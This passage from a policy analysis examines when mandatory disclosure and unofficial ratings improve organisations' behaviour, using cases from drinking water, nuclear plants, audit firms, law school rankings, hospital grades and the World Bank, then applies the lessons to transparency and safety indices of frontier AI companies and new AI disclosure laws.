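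| Toxics Release Inventory | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Chemical hazards at work | Low for workers, moderate for firms choosing suppliers | Low on workers, moderate on suppliers | Moderately effective |
| Heart surgery results, New York and Pennsylvania | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Notice of plant closings | Low | Low | Ineffective |

The pattern broadly fits the theory, but the Toxics Release Inventory and the heart surgery reports have different verdicts despite having the same two ratings. Fung and colleagues distinguish them only by adding a third rating, for how much conflicting goals and misunderstandings would interfere.

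The inventory also shows that disclosure can work without a public reaction. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) acknowledge in *Targeting Transparency* that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the public had reacted. Managers who fear for their reputation act on the reaction they expect. The verdict on disclosure in heart surgery may be too harsh for the same reason, since surgeons' results improved even though few patients went elsewhere.

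### Testing the conditions

Fung and colleagues list six features that make a problem suitable for disclosure and ten principles for designing a policy. The main requirements are a measure that allows comparison, information that reaches users when they are deciding, users who have a real choice, verification, and regular revision.

American tap water reports fall short on the first three conditions. The book describes their measures as confusing and hard to compare, small suppliers do not have to mail the reports to customers, and households can't easily switch supplier. Yet Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) found that disclosure cut violations by about 33% from their earlier level. Mailing the reports to customers or putting them online may have reduced violations further, but that result was less robust.

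This changes how to read the earlier Massachusetts study, which estimated that mailing the reports cut violations among large suppliers by 30% to 44%. Having to compile a report may have mattered more than delivering it. The gain was also small in absolute terms. According to Resources' *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, a large supplier had broken the rules about once every two years, so the estimated cut amounts to one fewer violation every five to seven years. Part of that reduction may reflect extra sampling rather than cleaner water.

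If the fall is at least partly real, none of the three conditions is necessary for improvement. They are necessary for selection, as with nursing homes, where families could easily compare star ratings and had other homes to choose from.

Disclosure may work even when ordinary users don't understand the information, because more expert readers can act on it. Since the 1980s, American employers have had to give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals. In one evaluation of 150 sheets, only 11% were accurate on all four points checked, and other studies found that workers understood about 60% of what they read. But employers, who had more expertise, also used the sheets, and in a government survey 30% of them said they had switched to safer chemicals.

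Disclosure seems to work only if some of the people who read the results can hurt the discloser. Few people applying for a mortgage look up a bank's lending figures, but community groups do, and regulators consider a bank's lending record when it wants to buy another bank. Banks tended to lend more to poorer customers before they applied to merge. It is less clear how much this helped minority borrowers. One study in the 2004 paper found that most of the growth in lending to them came from lenders not covered by the law that gave regulators this power.

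The organization that discloses must also be able to improve. A 1988 law requires large American employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing. By then the employer has made its decision, and workers have little time to find other jobs. The notice is simple, relevant and easy to obtain, yet it has rarely led an employer to reverse that decision.

Factories cut their toxic releases although nobody systematically audited their reports, so disclosure can prompt a response without verification. But verification is needed to know how large the improvement is, and without it a programme can reward the wrong organisations, as happened with the nursing homes that left out most of their residents' falls. Water reports are still weak in this respect, and NRDC's *EPA's New Rules for Drinking Water Right-to-Know Reporting Are a 'Mixed Bag'* criticises the latest rules for not explicitly forbidding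 suppliers to make false or misleading claims.

EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2024) revised the rules for water quality reports to make the reports clearer. Violations had fallen long before then, so the first gains did not depend on revising the rules. Revision matters more as organizations learn to get around the rules. For example, the energy company Enron kept losses out of its published accounts by moving them to separate entities, and Congress tightened the requirements only after the company collapsed in 2001.

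Even a well-designed disclosure policy suits only problems where uneven results are acceptable. Congress banned leaded petrol rather than requiring labels and letting drivers choose, because under labelling, children in some towns would have gone on breathing more lead than children in others.

### How far to trust the eight cases

With 16 features and principles and only eight cases, almost any pattern of success can be explained afterwards. Fung and colleagues rated both the conditions and the outcomes themselves, knowing the literature on both. A blind prediction of the outcomes would have been impressive, because there are 560 ways to rate three of the eight policies highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. The book's ratings are also not quite consistent. The last chapter counts nutrition labels among the policies embedded in the decisions of both users and disclosers,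 although the detailed analysis found that many shoppers made little use of them.

Another problem is that the eight cases leave out policies that failed early and disappeared, which might have met the same conditions. These are missing because, as the 2004 paper describes, the cases chosen were relatively mature, had strong public mandates and had attracted plenty of research.

Winston (2008), in *The Efficacy of Information Policy*, went further and found no persuasive evidence that any of the policies had worked. He objected that the book has no quantitative standard for success, and he offered other explanations for all three of its highly effective cases:

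- Early studies found that the 1933 law on company accounts did little for average share returns. A later study found that shareholders valued the extension of disclosure to more companies in 1964, but it could not rule out that their gains were managers' losses.
- The gap in home ownership between white and minority families narrowed by only two percentage points between 1989 and 1998, and lower interest rates or a stronger economy could account for that.
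- Food poisoning was falling across the country when Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grades.

Winston was right to distrust the restaurant result, although the main problem with it turned out to be a local salmonella outbreak. His general conclusion, that information policies are "weak solutions in search of a problem", holds up less well against later studies of workplace press releases and of mines, which had much better comparison groups. He also relied heavily on the idea that competition and lawsuits already keep companies honest, which is hard to reconcile with how much employers improved after reading that a neighbouring employer had been fined.

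### Nuclear plants and their private grades

If disclosure works by creating consequences for the organisation, a private rating with consequences might work as well. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades each plant. The public does not see the grades, but chief executives across the industry see how the plants compare, and a plant's grade affects its insurance premiums.

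Claims Journal (2010) credits the system's success to harsh private reviews and to top executives' involvement: they must attend a meeting on the evaluations and answer for plants that do badly. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's nuclear plant in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. Since he oversaw both, the contrast suggests that the reviews led him to pay closer attention to the nuclear plant, though any chairman would worry more about a nuclear plant than a coal plant.

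Utilities gave INPO this power over them because an accident at one plant would damage them all, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator. A hospital does not usually suffer when another does badly, which may be one reason the confidential reports in the Quebec trial had so little effect.

It is hard to know how much INPO has achieved. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, describes 20 years of steady improvement but credits the utilities and the NRC as well as INPO. INPO works with every American nuclear plant, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also inspects every plant, publishes its findings and can shut a plant down. INPO had been privately criticising the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years when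 the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

INPO's system may also depend on having a small group of members with a shared history. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are balking at joining. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO described a committee that listens to newcomers' concerns and considers how to adapt INPO's methods for them. Membership is voluntary, so INPO has little leverage over a company that never joins.

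### What secrecy buys

The usual defence of private ratings is that people are more honest when what they say isn't made public. American doctors and hospitals used this argument to defeat a 1999 proposal that hospitals publish errors that killed or seriously injured patients. According to Fung and colleagues, doctors warned that other doctors would hide their mistakes to avoid lawsuits.

Aviation provides the best support for this view. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped a crash, but the warning had not spread beyond their company. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report such incidents to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares anything with the aviation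 regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it.

The scheme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many of them about errors no inspector would have seen. That is good evidence that protecting people who report errors brings in more reports, though it doesn't show how many accidents the reports have prevented. NASA removes the names and puts the reports in a public database, so anyone can learn what went wrong.

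The argument for candour is therefore strongest for near misses and other facts that only insiders know. It is much weaker for facts that outsiders can establish, such as patient deaths, which New York could track without surgeons volunteering their death rates.

Bank supervisors have a different reason for secrecy. American examiners grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The grades influence the bank's deposit insurance premiums, and the bank is not allowed to publish them, partly because a bad grade could start a run. Publishing bad results does not always have that effect. In 2009 the Federal Reserve published stress test results for 19 large banks, ten of which needed more capital, and markets grew calmer, although the government had promised to supply the capital if investors would not.

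When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The findings were confidential, so depositors and investors did not know about them, but there was a run anyway. Publishing the findings earlier might have forced the bank to act, or it might have brought the run forward.

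Outsiders also can't tell whether a private reviewer is strict or the public regulator is missing something. In the 1990s a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader obtained what it said were confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993, and compared them with the NRC's findings. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group accused the NRC of having abandoned tough regulation. The NRC replied that INPO looks at more than safety and so naturally lists more problems. Readers couldn't settle the argument because nobody could independently confirm that the documents were genuine. One compromise is to let a public body see the private results. Two congressmen asked GAO (1991) to examine the NRC's relationship with INPO, and suggested that INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's own work.

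### Publication as a threat

America's regulator of auditors gives firms a chance to fix some problems before it makes them public. After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients. It publishes criticisms of a firm's quality controls, such as how the firm trains and supervises staff, only if the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

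The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms, publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months. This gives the firm a stronger reason to improve than immediate publication would, because fixing the faults in time prevents embarrassment that fixing them later couldn't undo. The threat only works if publication hurts the firm, and there is some evidence that it does. Albert Nagy found in 2014 that smaller audit firms lost market share after the board published such criticisms. Even the largest firms have missed the deadline, and publication can take much longer than 12 months. In 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte from an inspection four years earlier.

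Nagy's result shows that firms have a reason to respond, but not that their audits improve when they do. The board decides in private whether a remedy is good enough, and a firm might satisfy it with new manuals and training courses. Withholding part of the reports also deprives clients of information. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that companies choosing an auditor did not seem to treat the board's public reports as a signal of quality, perhaps because the most useful part was missing.

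In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate dropped the measure after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in such a bill, and the board's chair left that July. The 12-month rule is part of the 2002 Act, so new leaders can't remove it, but they can decide how strictly to judge a firm's remedies.

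## Ratings that no law requires

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can by statute demand an audit firm's files. Without such a power, a magazine, charity or users' group has to rely on public information, its own measurements and whatever organisations agree to send. It chooses its own criteria, so it can cover things that no regulator asks about, but the organisations it rates can always object to its choices. It also needs an income, which may come from selling its ratings or from the organisations it rates.

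Some raters don't need cooperation from the organisations they rate. IIHS can crash-test any car on sale, and the Chinese environmental group reads what cities put on their websites. Most raters need some answers from the organisations, and organisations with bad results have a reason not to reply.

### Why silence should be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that organisations may disclose bad results even if nobody can force them to. Suppose five hospitals have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each can publish its score or say nothing. Patients know the range of scores but can't tell the silent hospitals apart, so they assume each one has the silent group's average score.

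| Hospitals still silent | What patients assume about each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

In what economists call unravelling, each hospital that publishes its score lowers the average among those that haven't, which gives the next one a reason to publish. Eventually only the worst hospital hasn't published, and patients can work out its score.

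The argument assumes that hospitals can withhold a score but not fake it, that publishing is free, and that hospitals care what patients think. Patients must also know that each hospital has a score, agree on what counts as good, notice when a score is missing and draw the right conclusion. If publishing costs a hospital the equivalent of 15 points, the hospital that scored 40 ends up with 25 if it publishes and 30 if it stays silent, so it stays silent. If patients keep assuming that any silent hospital scored 60, the three hospitals with 60 or less have no reason to publish.

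In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a laboratory game to test whether people treat silence as bad news. Senders had private information that receivers lacked when they had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

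Patients and parents are probably even less suspicious of silence than players in a two-person game. A player can hardly miss that the other player has said nothing, but someone reading a table of hospitals may not notice that one is missing. Few people choose a surgeon or a school often enough to learn from feedback. An article on the economics website VoxEU concludes from this kind of research that policymakers should help customers interpret silence.

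### Environmental ratings of companies

KLD Research & Analytics rated American companies for investors who wanted to avoid polluters. It used public documents, press reports and conversations with managers to assign "strengths" for practices such as recycling and "concerns" for problems such as hazardous waste. In 2001 it extended its ratings to all of the thousand or so largest listed companies, and in 2003 to about 2,000 smaller ones. KLD chose these companies by size, not pollution, and they had not asked to be rated.

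Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to compare newly rated companies with others. Newly rated companies that received a poor rating, meaning at least one concern and no strengths, later cut their toxic emissions more than unrated companies and companies with better ratings did. Chatterji and Toffel had expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

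The size of the effect is much less certain. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, studied 252 companies between 2000 and 2004, using emissions reported to the Toxics Release Inventory. Converted into percentages, their simplest estimates imply that a poor rating cut a company's emissions by 83% relative to unrated companies, and a better or neutral rating by 92%. Ratings are very unlikely to have had such a large effect. The estimates are also too imprecise to show which group cut emissions more, so they don't support the idea that companies responded mainly to being shamed.

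The method probably exaggerates the cuts. Sharkey and Bromley analysed the logarithm of emissions, which gives great weight to any company whose reported releases fall to zero. One company's drop from 10,000 pounds to zero counts as much as 84% cuts at five others. Because of the inventory's reporting thresholds, such a drop can also be larger than the actual reduction in emissions.

Sharkey and Bromley mainly wanted to know whether companies also respond when their competitors are rated. They identified each company's competitors from the product descriptions in its annual filings, and calculated what share of them KLD had rated. On average, companies already rated cut their emissions more as this share rose, while unrated companies did not respond. The results also varied by industry:

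| Response to having more rated competitors | Less regulated industries | Heavily regulated industries |
|---|---|---|
| Companies rated poor | No clear change | Lower emissions |
| Companies rated good, mixed or neutral | Lower emissions | Lower emissions |
| Unrated companies | No clear change | Lower emissions |

Poorly rated companies also responded in highly competitive industries but not in less competitive ones. Unrated companies in regulated industries may have expected KLD to rate them next, or may have copied competitors that were already improving.

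These estimates are also too large. Across all companies, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of rated competitors went with 6.6% lower emissions, which would mean a ten-point rise cut emissions by about half. Sharkey and Bromley also modelled the general decline in emissions as a straight line, although KLD's coverage grew in two jumps. Anything else that reduced emissions soon after those jumps could therefore look like an effect of the ratings.

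A good rating may even do harm. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarises a study of KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings later performed worse. Managers may have relaxed, although regression to the mean would produce the same pattern unless the analysis corrected for it. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's concern ratings summarised past environmental performance fairly well and slightly predicted later pollution, but that its strength ratings did not accurately predict pollution.

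### Law schools and *U.S. News*

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools every year. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans and other staff about the ranking for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). Applicants' scores on the law school admission test counted towards a school's rank, so schools moved scholarship money towards students with high scores. Some steered weaker applicants into part-time courses, whose students the magazine did not count at the time. If a school with 200 full-time students moves the 30 with the lowest scores to an evening course, its median score rises from roughly that of the 100th-best student to that of the 85th-best, even though the school has admitted the same people.

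Schools also spent money on brochures for the deans and lawyers who filled in the magazine's reputation survey. The ranking counted graduates' employment too, and some schools gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates. According to Sharkey and Bromley's summary, Sauder and Espeland later found that law schools had at first condemned the ranking but did not want to lose the applicants and employers who valued it.

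In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had always ranked first, said it would stop cooperating with the US News rankings, and Harvard Law School followed within hours, according to The Harvard Crimson. One complaint was that the rankings pushed schools to spend financial aid on applicants with high scores instead of those in need. ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* reports that Yale and Harvard were the only law schools that gave aid entirely according to need. More than 60 schools eventually joined the boycott.

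The best schools were the first to withdraw, contrary to the unravelling argument, which predicts that the best organisations disclose first. Yale could do this because nobody would conclude that it was hiding poor results. The magazine could not sensibly give the lowest marks to schools that withheld data, because readers who saw Yale at the bottom would have stopped trusting the list.

*U.S. News* changed its method so that it no longer needed law schools' cooperation. It now relies more on data that they must report every year to their accreditor, the American Bar Association. According to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Law School Ranking*, 12 of the 14 leading schools boycotted the 2023–24 ranking, but the magazine ranked them anyway. Yale came first again, tied with Stanford. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) shows that both stayed first over the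 next two editions, while Virginia rose from 8th to 4th and New York University fell from 5th to 8th. In 2026, Stanford was first alone.

The boycott therefore changed the formula but did not end the ranking. The American Bazaar reports that ranks have been especially volatile since the change. It quotes the dean of Berkeley's law school, who blamed the school's latest fall on the formula and not on "any meaningful change in Berkeley Law".

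### Hospitals that declined Leapfrog's survey

The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit organisation, gives hospitals safety grades from A to F, based on data from CMS and answers to its own voluntary survey. It began giving hospitals that declined the survey the lowest score on measures that relied on it, so that patients did not have to infer poor performance from missing answers themselves.

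Five hospitals in the Palm Beach area of Florida, all owned by the Tenet Healthcare chain, sued Leapfrog Group in April 2025. Three received Fs and two received Ds in that spring's grades, according to Leapfrog Group (2025). WUSF (2025) reported that the hospitals called the grading method "rigged" and accused Leapfrog of pressing hospitals to pay for memberships, which Leapfrog denied.

After a five-day trial, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals on 6 March 2026 under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. He found that the method "has no scientific basis" and misrepresented hospitals' safety (Bloomberg Government, *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals*, 2026). Leapfrog had to remove three rounds of grades for the five hospitals. The judge also ordered it to notify customers who had paid to license its grades (Fierce Healthcare, *Leapfrog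 ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*).

In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* (2026), Binder called the decision a threat to patient safety. She argued that the disputed part of the method was unlikely to have changed the hospitals' overall grades. If so, Leapfrog took a large legal risk for a rule that made little difference to the five hospitals' grades.

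The 15-point example helps explain why the rule was hard to defend. Two hospitals, with scores of 20 and 40, stay silent, so the best estimate for either is 30. Giving both 20 underrates the second by 20 points. Real hospitals may also decline a survey because it takes staff time or because they distrust the rater. A silent hospital may well be worse than average, but a rater would need evidence of how much worse, such as the results of hospitals that first declined and later took part.

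According to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026), a federal judge rejected Leapfrog's challenge to the ruling in June 2026, after the ruling had already led Leapfrog to change how it grades hospitals. News organisations have backed Leapfrog, and Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reports that they see a threat to free speech and the press because journalists also publish critical ratings of organisations that refuse to answer questions.

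The dispute grew in November 2026, when Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued both Leapfrog and Binder. *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades* (Gay, 2026) reports the allegation that Leapfrog misled consumers by giving hospitals the lowest possible scores without supporting data. *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades* (LaPointe, 2026) adds that the attorney general accuses Leapfrog of presenting unvetted penalties as the work of experts.

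Raters can avoid this legal risk by stating only that a hospital declined to answer. But then they depend on readers to be suspicious, and the laboratory evidence suggests many won't be.

### Pressure on the World Bank

Organisations can also put pressure on the rater in private. From 2003 the World Bank, which lends to governments and is owned by them, published *Doing Business*, an index that eventually ranked 190 economies by how easily companies could do things like register, get a building permit and pay tax. Governments could not easily keep their countries out, because the Bank could read their laws and send questionnaires to local lawyers and accountants.

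Many governments tried hard to climb the ranking. India's government aimed for the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 one. In India, the index covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank.

In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank in its Doing Business report. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank's board and reported in September 2021 that the Bank's leaders had pressed staff to find ways to improve China's result. The resulting changes raised China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition, the same rank as the year before. WilmerHale also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and headed the International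 Monetary Fund by the time of the report, disputed the findings about her, and the Fund's board kept her in her job.

The Bank closed the index that month. In 2024 it launched a replacement, *Business Ready*, which scores countries by topic without an overall rank. That makes the results harder to summarize in a headline but gives governments less reason to contest small differences in position.

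### What gives an unofficial rating force

Like official disclosure, an unofficial rating influences an organisation when people with some power over that organisation use it. Law school deans could not stop applicants and employers from reading the *U.S. News* ranking, even if they disliked it. Poorly rated companies seem to have responded to the spread of KLD's ratings mainly where customers had alternatives or regulators were already paying attention. Accuracy seems to matter less, since law schools changed their admissions to suit a ranking that many of them thought was wrong.

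To keep that force, a rater needs data that organisations can't withhold. *U.S. News* survived the schools' boycott because their accreditor already required them to report much of the data *U.S. News* needed. Leapfrog lost in court over the part of its grades that depended on voluntary answers. A legal duty to publish the underlying facts can therefore strengthen private ratings, even if no official calculates a score.

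Conflicts of interest over funding are harder to avoid. A rater funded by reader subscriptions has less reason to please the organisations it rates than one that sells them licences or memberships, but readers often won't pay for a rating they can find free. Raters also face more pressure as their influence grows. Governments had little reason to lobby the World Bank over an index when few people read it, and much more once investors and voters cared about the rank.

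## Published assessments of frontier AI companies

Universities, charities and non-profit testers produce most of the published assessments of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Like Leapfrog, they depend heavily on public documents and answers the companies choose to give. The clearest case of AI companies improving after an assessment was published is older and involves much simpler programs, which guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's.

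### Face analysis after a public audit

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such programs on photographs of members of parliament. On 19 December 2017 they sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++, and the following February they published them with the companies' names. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the companies' updated programs and also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had left out (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

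| Share of faces misclassified | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon (not in first audit) | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not in first audit) | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5% |

The three named companies' programs made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women, the group for whom they had performed worst. The researchers had not given the companies the test photographs, so the companies are unlikely to have trained their programs just to pass this test. According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini concluded that physics had not caused the original problem.

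Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group because nobody ran the test on their programs in 2017. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. The study also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of private feedback. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice but only two weeks after the results became public, so it must have started work before publication, though it knew publication was coming.

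The audit covered one narrow task in which every photograph had a right answer, and the companies evidently knew how to do better. Assessments of frontier AI companies mostly cover policies and documents, where it is harder to say what counts as an error.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve as the basis for many products. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies that build such models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public, such as the amount of training data or the results of risk tests. The index measures only openness, so a company could score well by describing dangerous practices in full.

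Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the highest scores in the first edition ranged from 47 to 54. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes each edition. The last row of this table gives the average score of the six companies that appear in all three editions.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
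|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that submitted a report | None asked | 14 | 7 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Top score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Average of the same six companies | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Part of the 2024 rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers looked only for information that was already public, but in 2024 they asked companies to send reports and then published them. Each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which could account for most of the 21-point rise. These disclosures are still an effect of the index, since companies made them because the researchers asked. Some of the information was easy to provide, such as statements that a company had not used human labour to create training data.

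The 2025 fall is even harder to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". But some companies did become less open. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model, but did not publish these figures in 2025.

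Participation fell by half in 2025. The seven companies that sent reports averaged 54 points, and the six that the researchers assessed without a report averaged 25. Open companies are more willing to take part, but taking part also raises the score. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated 18.9 answers on average, and their scores rose by 9.7 points.

The index may also have influenced what companies disclose about security. Of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had published something on this, and Wan and colleagues credit the index for some of the new disclosures. The two groups differ, so the figures do not measure the size of the change.

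### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, tries to grade safety itself. Its staff gather evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a grade from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in six areas, and the overall score is the average of the six. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) was the first edition, and *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth.

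| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
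| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

No company has received a grade above C+. Most of the rise in the average grade came between the first two editions, when the institute also cut the number of indicators and changed the review panel. Only four reviewers have served on all four panels.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because 35 indicators carried over and six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also reviewed the December edition. The top three companies' scores hardly changed. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but this lowered its grade in the scorecard from C+ to C, and the report's text still gives it a C+. The score of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then down to 0.47 within a year, though its practices probably did not change that much.

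The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. For example, if four reviewers grade each area and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average for one area has a standard error of 0.3. The average over six areas has a standard error of about 0.12 if the reviewers' errors are independent across areas, but near 0.3 if reviewers who are strict in one area are equally strict in the others. Changes of a few hundredths of a point are therefore too small to distinguish from reviewer error.

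The leading companies weakened some of their most important promises while the institute was grading them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged in some form to pause if their models came close to specified dangers. By July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework, the document that sets out how it will handle severe risks, rose from C+ in December to B- in July. Reviewers liked many of the framework's details, and an average grade can rise even when the most demanding commitment is removed.

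The index may have had more influence on smaller matters. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same. Of those four, only Anthropic had done so by June 2026. OpenAI had published its policy after journalists revealed that it had restricted what departing staff could say about it, so press coverage may have been a stronger influence than any grade.

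Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also reports his view that companies have become more willing to take part. Five companies answered the survey in December 2025, and five answered in July 2026. The July edition covered one more company, and xAI had stopped answering. Tegmark has an interest in the index having influence, and nobody outside the companies can check his claim about their internal discussions.

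### Indices and legal deadlines

Laws on frontier AI arrived while these indices were running, so any improvement in scores may be due to the laws or to the indices. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, which matches a category in the EU's code of practice.

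In July 2025 the institute urged Zhipu AI to publish the framework it had promised at an international summit in Seoul the year before. A year later the company, by then called Z.ai, still had not published one, and neither had DeepSeek, Alibaba or the French company Mistral. All four had poor grades. A promise and a poor grade were evidently not enough to get Z.ai to publish, whereas the American companies that did publish also faced a new law in California. This is consistent with the law having had more influence than the index, but the American companies also differ from the other four in size, customers and public profile.

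The transparency index gives less evidence about how law affects disclosure. Companies that signed all or part of the EU code scored 11.2 points higher in 2025 than the others. However, the code came out halfway through the assessment, and Wan and colleagues believe it had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. Companies that were already more open were probably more willing to sign.

A legal duty to publish can also fail. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants to commission a yearly audit for bias by race and sex and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits.

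The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because the law applies only if the tool largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one hiding a bad result. Enforcement was also weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

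### Who sees what under the new laws

The main laws on frontier AI split information between the public and officials.

| | The public sees | Only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, and a report on each new model with a summary of its catastrophic risks | Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
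| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incident reports, due within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of training data, and shortened safety documents where needed to manage risk | Full frameworks and detailed reports on each model |

California's heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of incidents, which will show what kinds of thing go wrong without identifying the companies. Anonymity protects candid reporting but removes any effect on a company's reputation.

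SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

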